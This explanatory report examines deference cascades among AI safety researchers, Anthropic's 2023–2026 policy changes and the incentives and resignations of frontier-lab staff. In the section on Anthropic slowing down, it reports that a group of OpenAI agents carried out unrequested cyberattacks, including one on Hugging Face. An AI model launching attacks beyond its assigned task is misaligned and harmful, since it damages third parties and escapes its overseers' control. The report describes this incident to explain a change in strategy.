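Shlegeris wanted to avoid a culture in which people are too embarrassed to say that they don't follow an argument, so nobody finds its flaws. He also wanted to avoid one in which people look down on anyone who believes something on trust. He suspected that effective altruist students had become less sceptical since 2015, when he belonged to the group at Stanford, partly because the movement had begun to present a more uniform view.

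He also said that people generally have better opinions the longer they have been in effective altruism. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that this fails on any question the whole movement gets wrong, where experienced members would have worse opinions than newcomers. No one in the movement would notice, because they would all share the error. Ngo's point also applies to Nanda's advice to average the opinions of several experts, since averaging helps only if the experts make different mistakes.

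### Whether beginners should work on senior people's problems

Some researchers advise beginners to let senior people guide their choice of project. A beginner might write down at least ten ideas, ask someone senior to pick the best few, and favour any project that a respected researcher offers to supervise. They argue that beginners mostly have bad ideas because they don't know the existing work, misunderstand what the field is trying to achieve, or lack hands-on experience. One supporter guessed that this was true of more than 95% of new AI PhD students at Berkeley, a very selective programme, and that over 80% of those who finished would call their early ideas significantly worse than their later ones.

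Critics object that some of the best early work in AI safety came from people who followed their curiosity and ignored authority. They cite John Wentworth's forum posts and the paper that introduced mesa-optimisers (trained models that pursue goals of their own). Supporters of deference reply that the paper's junior authors had talked a great deal with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation, and that Wentworth may not have been a beginner. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has told beginners to trust their intuitions, but success stories like his are a biased sample because people who trusted bad intuitions are seldom asked for advice.

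The critics have a better argument against relying on graduates' own judgment of their early ideas. A few years of training can change which questions a person finds interesting, so graduates judge those ideas by standards they learned from their supervisors. For decades, physicists told students that the meaning of quantum mechanics was a poor thesis topic, and critics think this delayed the discovery of quantum computing. Most students who took the advice would probably have agreed by their fourth year that their original questions were naive. Their agreement does not show whether they had learned something or lost a good question.

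Supporters and critics of deference disagree less than they seem to. Supporters want juniors to become more independent over time, and critics accept that juniors should learn from people with better judgement if they choose those people carefully. Deference probably works best where senior researchers have already divided a subject into manageable problems, which is less true of much alignment research. Neither side has data. A fair test would collect students' project ideas when they arrive and have outsiders rate them years later, without knowing who proposed them or which ones a supervisor liked.

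### How a group can copy its way into a mistake

Deference can help each person who defers and still harm the group. Suppose researchers are choosing between two directions, A and B, that are equally likely at the start to be the better one. Each researcher has private evidence that points to the better direction two times in three. They choose in turn, and each can see the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If what a researcher learns from the earlier choices and her own evidence balance out, she follows her own evidence.

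The first person follows her own evidence, so her choice reveals it. The second person also ends up following his own evidence. If it agrees with her choice, he makes the same one, and if it disagrees, the evidence is tied and he goes with his own.

If the first two people both chose A, the third knows of two pieces of evidence for A. She chooses A even if her own evidence points to B, because that evidence is outnumbered two to one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade.

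| First two choices | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone copies the right choice |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone copies the wrong choice |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The evidence cancels out and the next two people start afresh |

A split only delays the outcome. When a herd does form, it is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so it ends up wrong one time in five:

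1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

The herd also forms quickly. There is a 56% chance that it has formed after two people, and a 98% chance after ten.

Copying is the right decision for each later person. She would be wrong one time in three if she judged alone, so copying the others improves her chances, much as Nanda argues.

For the group, copying wastes almost all of the evidence. If 101 researchers had pooled what they knew and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand, but a herd of 101 is only about as reliable as five people who vote on their own evidence. The herd's agreement also looks much more convincing than it is. Ten people who had independently reached the same answer would justify odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour, while ten people in a herd justify odds of only 4 to 1. Nanda worries about the same mistake, in which he works on something because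 Alice thinks it matters, Bob joins because two people now believe it, and Charlie then sees three believers.

A respected senior researcher can start a herd alone. Suppose the first person to choose is right four times in five, and everyone knows it. The second person will copy her even against his own evidence, and so will everyone else. The herd is again wrong one time in five, but its choice now rests on one person's evidence. If her reputation is exaggerated and she is right only two times in three, the whole herd is wrong one time in three, and her followers would have done just as well by judging alone.

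Real researchers can explain their reasons, publish results and change their minds, so herds among them should break up more easily where experiments give clear answers. For example, Google DeepMind's published tests of sparse autoencoders gave researchers a reason to move away from that method, regardless of what its senior supporters thought.

Even in the example, a herd is fragile. Suppose the first two people chose A and the third says, "I'm choosing A, but my own evidence pointed to B." The fourth then knows of two pieces of evidence for A and one for B. If his own evidence also points to B, the evidence is tied and he chooses B, so his choice again depends on his own evidence. If everyone reported their own evidence separately from their choice, the group could pool all of it, and people could still defer when making decisions. Nanda tries to do this by separating what he believes based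 on his own reasoning from what he believes after taking other people's views into account.

### Who people defer to about AI timelines

AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach or pass human ability, are a likely subject for a cascade because few people have time to work out their own. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named up to three people or sources they deferred to most. The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each named at least twice as often as any other answer.

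The views of some of the other popular names were not independent of Cotra's. Clarke groups her with Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and "bio anchors", a method of forecasting from estimates of the human brain's computing power, because their views rest on similar assumptions. Nanda's essay mentions a forecast of about 30 years that is based on the same method and partly on the fact that many smart people believe it. Someone who averaged the forecasts of Cotra, Karnofsky and Nanda might therefore count one argument three times.

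The survey was open to anyone, so its respondents may not be typical. Clarke suspected that people with inside views were more eager to answer, and a commenter added that some people without them might be reluctant to admit it, even to themselves. Both effects would make the community look more independent than it was. Some of the less popular sources may also have been deferring to the more popular ones.

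*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people who give a date also say whose view it is based on. Listeners can then avoid counting the same source twice. In a comment on *Broad timelines*, another forecaster says they give probabilities closer to their own view than to the view they hold after deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades". They admit the two are hard to separate, because their own view came from talking to many other people.

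### Why people copy more than the skill

In the example, researchers copied only a choice between A and B. Junior researchers may also pick up a mentor's opinions about frontier labs, politics or how many hours to work. The anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White offer an explanation in *The evolution of prestige* (2001). They distinguish prestige, which people grant freely, from dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. In their theory, people evolved to seek out the most successful person to learn from, and to flatter that person in return for their company. Newcomers who can't yet judge skill can save effort by copying whoever already receives the most deference.

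Learners copy many of a successful person's habits because they can't tell which ones cause the success. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) gives the example of a good hunter, who may succeed because of his bows, his tracking or his sleep. A beginner who copies everything will probably pick up the habits that matter, but will also pick up useless ones, such as wearing the hunter's magic charm. Similarly, a junior researcher who doesn't know what makes her mentor's work good has some reason to copy the mentor's general outlook, and may take on values that have nothing to do with the quality of that work.

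The evidence for the theory is mixed. In one experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, adults designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long other players had looked at each competitor's design. They tended to copy the designs that got the most attention. When the game later showed scores too, players relied on attention about as much as on scores, even though attention was unrelated to success. This may just have been a habit from the earlier rounds.

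Experimental support for broad copying is weaker. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) had children aged three and four watch two adults, one of whom got more attention from bystanders. The children preferred that adult's choices, but those who had seen her choose only foods did not follow her choice of objects, and vice versa. Jiménez and Mesoudi know of no other experiment on whether prestige carries over from one subject to another. The children also watched a stranger for only a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence about people who work under someone for a year.

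Prestige can also outlast the usefulness of the skill that earned it. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, villagers still respected good hunters after hunting had become less important to them, but they did not let those hunters influence community decisions and listened more to people with schooling and fluent Spanish. AI research changes much faster than a village economy, so a senior researcher may owe her reputation to work on systems that differ greatly from current ones. Junior researchers would do well to follow the Tsimane by respecting her past work but deciding separately whether to trust her present judgement.

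### What junior researchers keep to themselves

A junior researcher whose evidence contradicts her mentor's view can help the group only if she says so. In *Prestige Tax* (April 2026), James-Hartree asked junior staff at AI safety organisations to fill in a four-minute anonymous survey about what they don't tell their research leads. The survey was open to interns and anyone with less than five years' experience. James-Hartree wanted to know whether they were holding back technical disagreements, basic questions or complaints about the organisation, and whether they did so to protect their reputations, to avoid wasting senior people's time or because they lacked confidence.

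James-Hartree does not appear to have published any results from the survey by early December 2026. The case for it rests on research in other workplaces, including a 2003 study that James-Hartree cites for the claim that 85% of employees had withheld important information from supervisors for fear of social consequences. Even if that figure applies to AI safety, it does not measure how often people stay silent or how much their silence matters, and most people have probably kept quiet in front of a boss at some point.

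The survey may exaggerate the problem. Before they answer, respondents read in the invitation that silence is probably a serious bottleneck, and people who feel unable to speak have more reason to take part. James-Hartree also works for an institute that develops ways to improve discussion in research teams and so has an interest in finding that teams need them. A stronger study would put the same questions to junior staff in ordinary machine learning groups and ask the research leads what they thought their juniors were holding back.

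### Whether written norms would break a cascade

A research community could also require people to publish evidence that goes against the prevailing view. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of eight principles, including transparency, full reporting of failed and null results, independent verification, attempts by critics to break a result, and a written list of what remains uncertain. Its requirements get stricter as more depends on a claim.

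| Type of claim | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Exploratory ideas | Label guesses as guesses, keep a simple list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest |
| Findings used to steer research | Plan the analysis in advance, report null results and give others what they need to repeat the work |
| Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk | Also have outsiders repeat the work or try to break it |
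| Claims used to justify releasing a system | Follow all eight principles, with documented exceptions for dangerous information |

The rule on null results would help most directly. In the cascade example, a researcher whose experiment pointed to B would have to publish the result even if she then chose A, and the next person could take it into account. The rule would also change current practice considerably. Keivan Navaie, who wrote the proposal, scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on each principle, and all eight got 0 for full reporting. The papers were not a random sample, and Navaie did most of the scoring.

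But people who follow a herd may never run the experiment that would prove it wrong. The code partly deals with this by using a lottery to pick some of the more serious safety claims for an independent check, whether or not anyone doubts them. Suppose a herd has formed and outsiders then publish a test that is right two times in three, which makes it just as reliable as each researcher's own evidence. If later researchers give the test the same weight as one colleague's evidence, the chance that the herd ends up wrong falls from 20% to about 15%. A more reliable test would reduce it further.

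The lottery would miss many of the cascades that matter to junior researchers. A finding that draws people into a research direction counts as "used to steer research", so its authors must make the work replicable, but nobody has to replicate it. None of the principles requires researchers to say which of their beliefs they hold on trust, though they could include this in the list of uncertainties, much as Shlegeris suggests. The code also covers only research claims, so it doesn't apply to a junior researcher's decision to join a frontier lab because her mentor approves of it.

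A laboratory also has little reason to adopt the code alone, because it would pay for extra checks while its competitors did not. Navaie suggests that conferences require compliance, that regulators include similar rules in their standards, and that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. The funding idea looks most promising for junior researchers, who would otherwise test a senior person's work at their own expense. Conference rules would have less effect, since many safety researchers post their results on forums and never submit them to a conference.

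## Anthropic's change of strategy and its employees' accounts of it

Anthropic is probably the frontier lab that a safety-minded mentor would be most willing to recommend to a junior researcher. Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. The company has since explained its strategy publicly several times, so outsiders can compare its early promises with its later conduct, which they can rarely do with a person's values. Company documents don't show what employees care about, and the best evidence on that comes from a few people who explained why they joined or left.

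### Staying near the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls wondering whether to work in AI at all. He decided that the danger depended on how people built the technology, and that a careful company could make the whole industry safer through a "Race to the Top". Other companies could adopt the safety methods it published, and would have to match its good practices to attract talented staff. When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few recruits did this.

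Shaya Zarkesh, a former employee, writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (*A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, 2026). Zarkesh joined only in October 2024, so this account is second-hand. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists capabilities as one of the company's three research areas.

In that essay, Anthropic argued that safety researchers needed access to the most capable models. It reasoned that the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods worked only on large models, and that only such models could provide convincing evidence of danger. But Anthropic also wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress, so it generally did not publish its capabilities research. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once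 other companies' public models had nearly caught up.

This was a reasonable policy, because a release adds less to a race when rivals already offer something similar. But a company that follows it will relax its restraint whenever its rivals catch up. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak found it unpersuasive, partly because it did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, which he thought would all favour going faster. Anthropic did acknowledge that working on AI might have biased its judgement that its forecast of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong.

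### The commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. PC Gamer quotes a passage saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards could not keep up.

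Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will try to meet the industry-wide standard if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, but that it cannot commit to meeting it alone.

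Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because of what it had learned. It had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but the tests turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might be impossible for one company to provide.

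Anthropic also gave competition as a reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

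The new policy added some obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and have outside experts review it in certain circumstances. It must also publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them, but the goals are not binding.

Whether Anthropic would have endorsed this change in 2023 is debatable. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers did not make similar commitments, and had expected to need governments' help with the most demanding safeguards. But *Core views* had already warned that rapid progress might set off races between companies. A promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic gave up its promise because of the competitive pressure that the promise was supposed to withstand. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible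 Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

### A turn towards slowing down

Later in 2026 Anthropic became more cautious. In September, Amodei called for AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group could do catastrophic damage.

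Amodei maintains that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the extra time well. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a clear case of changing a plan in response to facts. But critics of the 2023 models also worried about how fast companies would build the next ones, and an earlier slowdown might have given governments more time to prepare.

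On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

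Anthropic had gone public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its shares jumped on news of the delay, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if investors punished it for being careful.

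### Zarkesh's argument

Zarkesh posted the letter on 26 November 2026, about three months after resigning from Anthropic. There, Zarkesh had trained models to operate computers, which is capabilities research, and later led a team responsible for internal research infrastructure. Zarkesh was therefore not a safety researcher who gradually moved into capabilities, but had joined largely for altruistic reasons, believing that the world would be better off if people who understood the risks built the technology.

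Zarkesh argues that someone who trusts Anthropic's motives more than its rivals' has an altruistic reason to want it to stay ahead. Any precaution that might let a rival overtake it then seems morally as well as commercially harmful. Zarkesh came to think that Anthropic required very strong reasons for decisions that risked its position.

The bar for a delay depends on how dangerous employees think the rivals are. Suppose an employee thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely if Anthropic leads and 30% likely if a rival does, and that each has an even chance of leading. A delay would cut the risk from Anthropic to 6% but raise the rival's chance of leading to 60%. The overall risk would rise from 20% to 20.4%, so she opposes the delay. If she put the rival's risk at 15%, the same delay would reduce the overall risk from 12.5% to 11.4%, and she would support it.

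The reasoning is valid in both cases, but nobody can measure the rival's risk, and an employee who wants to continue her work has a motive to estimate it high. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has the same motive, because the more charitably it views OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the harder it is to justify its own speed. Zarkesh also believes that Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and China has made national and international cooperation harder.

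Employees who think of themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may be harmful, and Zarkesh found it "deeply unsettling". Employees can relieve this cognitive dissonance by resigning or by continuing to believe that the rivals are worse. A bias is also hard to notice when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share it. Zarkesh had doubts before leaving but saw the full extent of their own motivated reasoning only afterwards, in a period that included hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists.

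Those conversations may have influenced Zarkesh too. Someone who leaves a company and spends three months among outsiders may absorb their views, as she once absorbed her colleagues'. She also has a motive to conclude that leaving was right. Zarkesh's account would be stronger evidence if it came with notes from 2024 on how far to trust OpenAI and why.

Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its safety research, its openness, its work on regulation and its recent "meaningful unilateral sacrifices", including the training delay. Amodei announced the delay four days after Zarkesh first posted the letter, so Zarkesh probably added the praise for these sacrifices in the update of 1 December. The delay counts against the strongest version of the argument, because Anthropic accepted some risk of falling behind.

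Zarkesh's main worry for the future is that Anthropic will reject a workable agreement to slow down. In November OpenAI published data on how well successive models predicted text, which Zarkesh saw as a step towards a shared measure of progress. Zarkesh concedes that such a measure might favour OpenAI and is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Every measure has faults like these, so Anthropic will always have reasonable objections, and may be unable to tell which of them it would still raise if it had no competitors.

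### Sharma's departure and Carlsmith's arrival

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team according to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*, left on 9 February 2026, two weeks before the company dropped its commitment to pause. In his resignation letter, which he republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" in himself, in society at large, and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

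Sharma's letter describes a gap between values and conduct, not a change in values. He praised his colleagues' sincerity and kindness and was proud of his own work, which included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He did not describe any specific decision he objected to, and said confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing two internal documents in which he discussed these pressures in more detail. He also wanted to write and perhaps study poetry. The letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt pressure to compromise, but it doesn't show who applied the pressure or whether he gave in to it.

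Before the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote down his views. He thought that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He wanted to help design Claude's character and to see first-hand how people develop frontier models. He also believed that Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, because it was unusually likely to do things like share evidence of danger and support sensible regulation.

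Carlsmith expected the job to affect his judgement. He thought people absorb the beliefs of those around them and that the company might be an echo chamber. A high salary and shares could make him reluctant to harm its business, and being an employee could make him more guarded in public. He planned to keep in touch with people who held different views and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. He and Anthropic also agreed that he would need its approval only for what he wrote about his work there.

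He would not promise to resist every argument that moved him closer to his colleagues' views, because he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. This is sensible, since such a promise would have prevented learning as well as drift. But he recorded that he was much more worried about losing control of AI than he thought the typical Anthropic employee was, so if he becomes less worried, he and others can compare his new reasons with the old ones.

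### Shares, donation pledges and friends

Shares give employees a direct stake in the company's commercial success. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million in shares and a long pause would cut their value by a fifth. The pause would cost her $400,000, so she would have a strong motive to find fault with the case for it.

Many Anthropic employees plan to donate much of their equity to charity, and some have made legally binding pledges to do so. One employee has said that the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter of theirs.

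A pledge reduces an employee's personal stake but may increase her charities' stake. If the researcher joined early and pledges half her shares, the fall in value costs her only $200,000. But her charities would have received $1 million from her and a $3 million match from the company, so they lose $800,000 if the match is also in shares. She may then oppose the pause for the sake of the people those charities help. This motive is more admirable, but it leads her to the same position and may be harder to resist because she will not think of it as greed. Zarkesh describes the same problem, in which good intentions make staying ahead look altruistic.

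Giving up equity altogether would remove this bias. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, gave up his equity to leave. Carlsmith accepted shares, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own and his family's security, and said he might give them up later. He pointed out that if only safety staff had to do without shares and got nothing in return, strong researchers who cared about money as well as safety might choose capabilities jobs. Anthropic could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash, but they would still depend on the company for their salary.

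A pledge to donate shares does not reduce social pressure, and friendships are harder to give up than shares. An employee who concludes that Anthropic does more harm than good has to accept that her friends' work is harmful too, and may have to tell them so. Carlsmith worried that so many safety researchers were joining Anthropic that the field would become less willing to criticise it. Researchers who think nobody should work at a frontier lab face the same kind of pressure, because many of their friends would disapprove if they changed their minds.

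### Why Anthropic's staff expect rapid progress

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that most people at the company had become increasingly convinced that AI would keep improving rapidly.

Selection, socialisation and better information could each have produced this agreement. In 2019 several of the future founders showed that models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data, and people who shared their expectations were probably more likely to apply. Newcomers may also have adopted the expectations of their colleagues and managers. Anthropic itself pointed out that AI had already overcome several expected obstacles, such as logical reasoning. Employees can also see how quickly unreleased models are improving.

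Even if the employees turn out to be right, some of them may have reached the correct answer by copying their colleagues.

Anthropic could learn more by asking everyone who receives a job offer, including those who decline it, for their forecasts at the time and again two years later. If nearly all new recruits already expected rapid progress, selection would explain most of the agreement. If recruits became more confident but people who declined did not, the company could compare employees who worked with unreleased models with those in departments that never saw them. A larger change among those who worked with the models would suggest that better information was the cause.

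None of this would show whether the staff's values had changed, because a person who expects rapid progress may be eager to bring it about or afraid of where it could lead.

### *Challenger* and the normalisation of deviance

A company's standards can also slip while everyone in it still cares about safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that the same thing could be happening at AI companies.

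Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had documented damage to the seals after earlier flights, but each shuttle had returned safely, and people came to treat the damage as acceptable. The launch schedule had slipped repeatedly, which added pressure to fly. At first, engineers had to show that a flight was safe, but eventually anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe.

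On 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned NASA that the booster seals might fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

Shuttles had completed 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last one, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if every launch had a 4% chance of ending in disaster, there would be a 38% chance of completing 24 in a row without one.

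In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch believed it was safe and followed NASA's procedures. They still valued the astronauts' lives, but their idea of acceptable risk had changed.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, barriers that keep warnings from decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. All four could arise at a frontier lab. For example, each model that a company releases without a catastrophe may make it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one. But the researchers chose their three main cases, which also include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, from organisations that had already failed. They acknowledge that these cases cannot be used to estimate how often relaxed standards end in disaster.

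They also acknowledge that revised safety policies and departing researchers are consistent with either normalisation or learning, and suggest a partial test. If a company is learning, its changes should follow new information about safety. If its standards are slipping, the changes should follow competitive events, and its rules should become more permissive over time. Anthropic's stated reasons for three of its changes give mixed results.

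| Change | New information about safety | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Released Claude, by March 2023 | None given | Rivals' public models had nearly caught up |
| Ended the commitment to pause, February 2026 | Tests for dangerous abilities were ambiguous | Rivals might carry on without safeguards |
| Slowed down, September–November 2026 | AI was speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies | None given, and the delay gave rivals time to catch up |

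The February change fits normalisation best, because Anthropic replaced a firm commitment with non-binding goals and made some of its promises depend on what competitors do. But it also added risk reports and outside review. Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, whereas NASA's standard slipped gradually, with no single decision to lower it. Anthropic also says that it introduced stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, while NASA kept launching despite doubts about the O-rings.

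A more basic problem with the test is that Anthropic presents competition as a safety consideration, because it believes the world is more dangerous if less careful companies lead. An employee who accepts this will regard almost any response to a rival as a response to new information about safety. Outsiders can't tell from the company's published reasons alone whether it was responding to a rival or to new safety information. Internal records would help more, especially those showing how managers responded when staff reported small problems and whether that response changed as more models came out without serious harm.

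### Whether the changes were justified

According to Nolan, by late November 2026 Anthropic faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Zarkesh complains that the company went from trying not to accelerate progress to wanting to push towards self-improving AI, and that it weakened its safety policies, including the commitment to pause, under competitive pressure.

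In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. On this view, Anthropic's good intentions make little difference, and its strategy was wrong from the start. The decisive mistake would therefore predate the change of strategy in February 2026, and employees could make it without any drift in their values.

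Amodei replies that Anthropic's basic theory has not changed but that events are now moving faster. He admits that a leading company has more influence over others but also accelerates the field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing the two. He says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In his view, stopping altogether would deprive people of the benefits of powerful AI and let authoritarian states build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

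Defenders are right that a company should change its strategy when the facts change. The pause commitment in Anthropic's 2023 plan rested on assumptions about tests and governments that turned out to be too optimistic, and keeping it might have let companies with weaker safeguards take the lead. Critics can answer that Anthropic's own work helped create the race it now cites as a reason for changing its plans.

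Much of this dispute depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. Carlsmith felt worse about the future when he imagined the industry without the company, but he added that a fair comparison must also consider what its staff would be doing instead. Some might have joined OpenAI and made it more careful, or made its models more capable. Others might have worked for governments or non-profits. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so employees and critics can each choose the version that supports their own decisions.

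Anthropic could make its future changes easier to judge by stating in advance what evidence would make it stop. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, without specifying what would persuade him. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee speaking only for himself, has said he would want to stop if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he thinks the decision should depend on whether a pause would lead governments or other companies to act, and he does not think he can draw a line in advance. He is honest about how difficult the judgement is, but his approach leaves it to people who will be under the pressures Zarkesh describes.

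## Researchers who dissented at OpenAI and Anthropic

Several of the longest-serving staff at frontier labs have grown more worried about AI, or at least more willing to say so. If working at a lab steadily wore down people's concern, these staff would be the least worried. Some resigned in protest from 2024 onwards, and by 2026 many who stayed were pressing their employers to change course.

### Departures from OpenAI

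Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He was accusing the company of drifting. He then joined Anthropic to continue similar research, which suggests that his own aims had stayed the same.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, first tried to change the company from the inside. In October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with him and seven other former employees of frontier labs. According to Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, Kokotajlo found that OpenAI's leaders listened carefully, said they agreed, and then did nothing. He uses the term "moral debt" for the labs' strategy of gaining power by building a dangerous technology and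 promising to do good with that power later. As long as its rivals keep building the technology, a lab can always put off keeping that promise. Zarkesh later made a similar argument about Anthropic.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company required him to sign an agreement not to criticise it if he wanted to keep his vested equity (shares he had already earned). He refused, but ultimately kept the equity. Such terms make departures much harder to interpret. If ten people leave unhappy and eight of them sign, the public hears from only two and can't distinguish the other eight from people who left content.

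In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter demanding a "right to warn" the public. They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Barrabi, 2024, *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT*).

Fortune (2024) reports that by that August, only about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) remained. Kokotajlo thought those who left had not coordinated and were "individually giving up". Leike had given up on OpenAI but not on AI safety. If the others were like him, the company lost nearly half of the people most likely to object to its plans without anyone's values changing.

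In February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, including Mrinank Sharma, resigned publicly within about a week, as Barrett reports in *AI safety shake-up* (2026). That month OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting humanity. Closing a team leaves fewer people whose job is to ask whether the company is keeping to its purpose, though it doesn't change the members' minds.

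Some people who stayed may have been too busy to ask themselves whether to leave. David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for twelve model releases, described his resignation in The Atlantic in October 2026. According to Huxiu's summary, he and his colleagues hurried from one release to the next, with little time to consider deeper changes. Richard Feynman gave much the same reason for never asking himself whether to leave Los Alamos.

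### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher, joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned in September, aged 27. He told New York Magazine that the job felt at first like any other mathematical research. He knew that the industry mattered, but thought he could leave the philosophical and strategic questions to other people.

Coxon became frightened when he saw what the next models were expected to do. Researchers still had to give the existing models ideas and watch them closely. He thought a later generation might have ideas as good as the researchers' own, so that a person would only need to tell it to do good research and let it run.

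A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year settled the matter. Coxon recalls that some of the people involved no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had assumed that all of society would be taking AI seriously by the time superintelligence was close.

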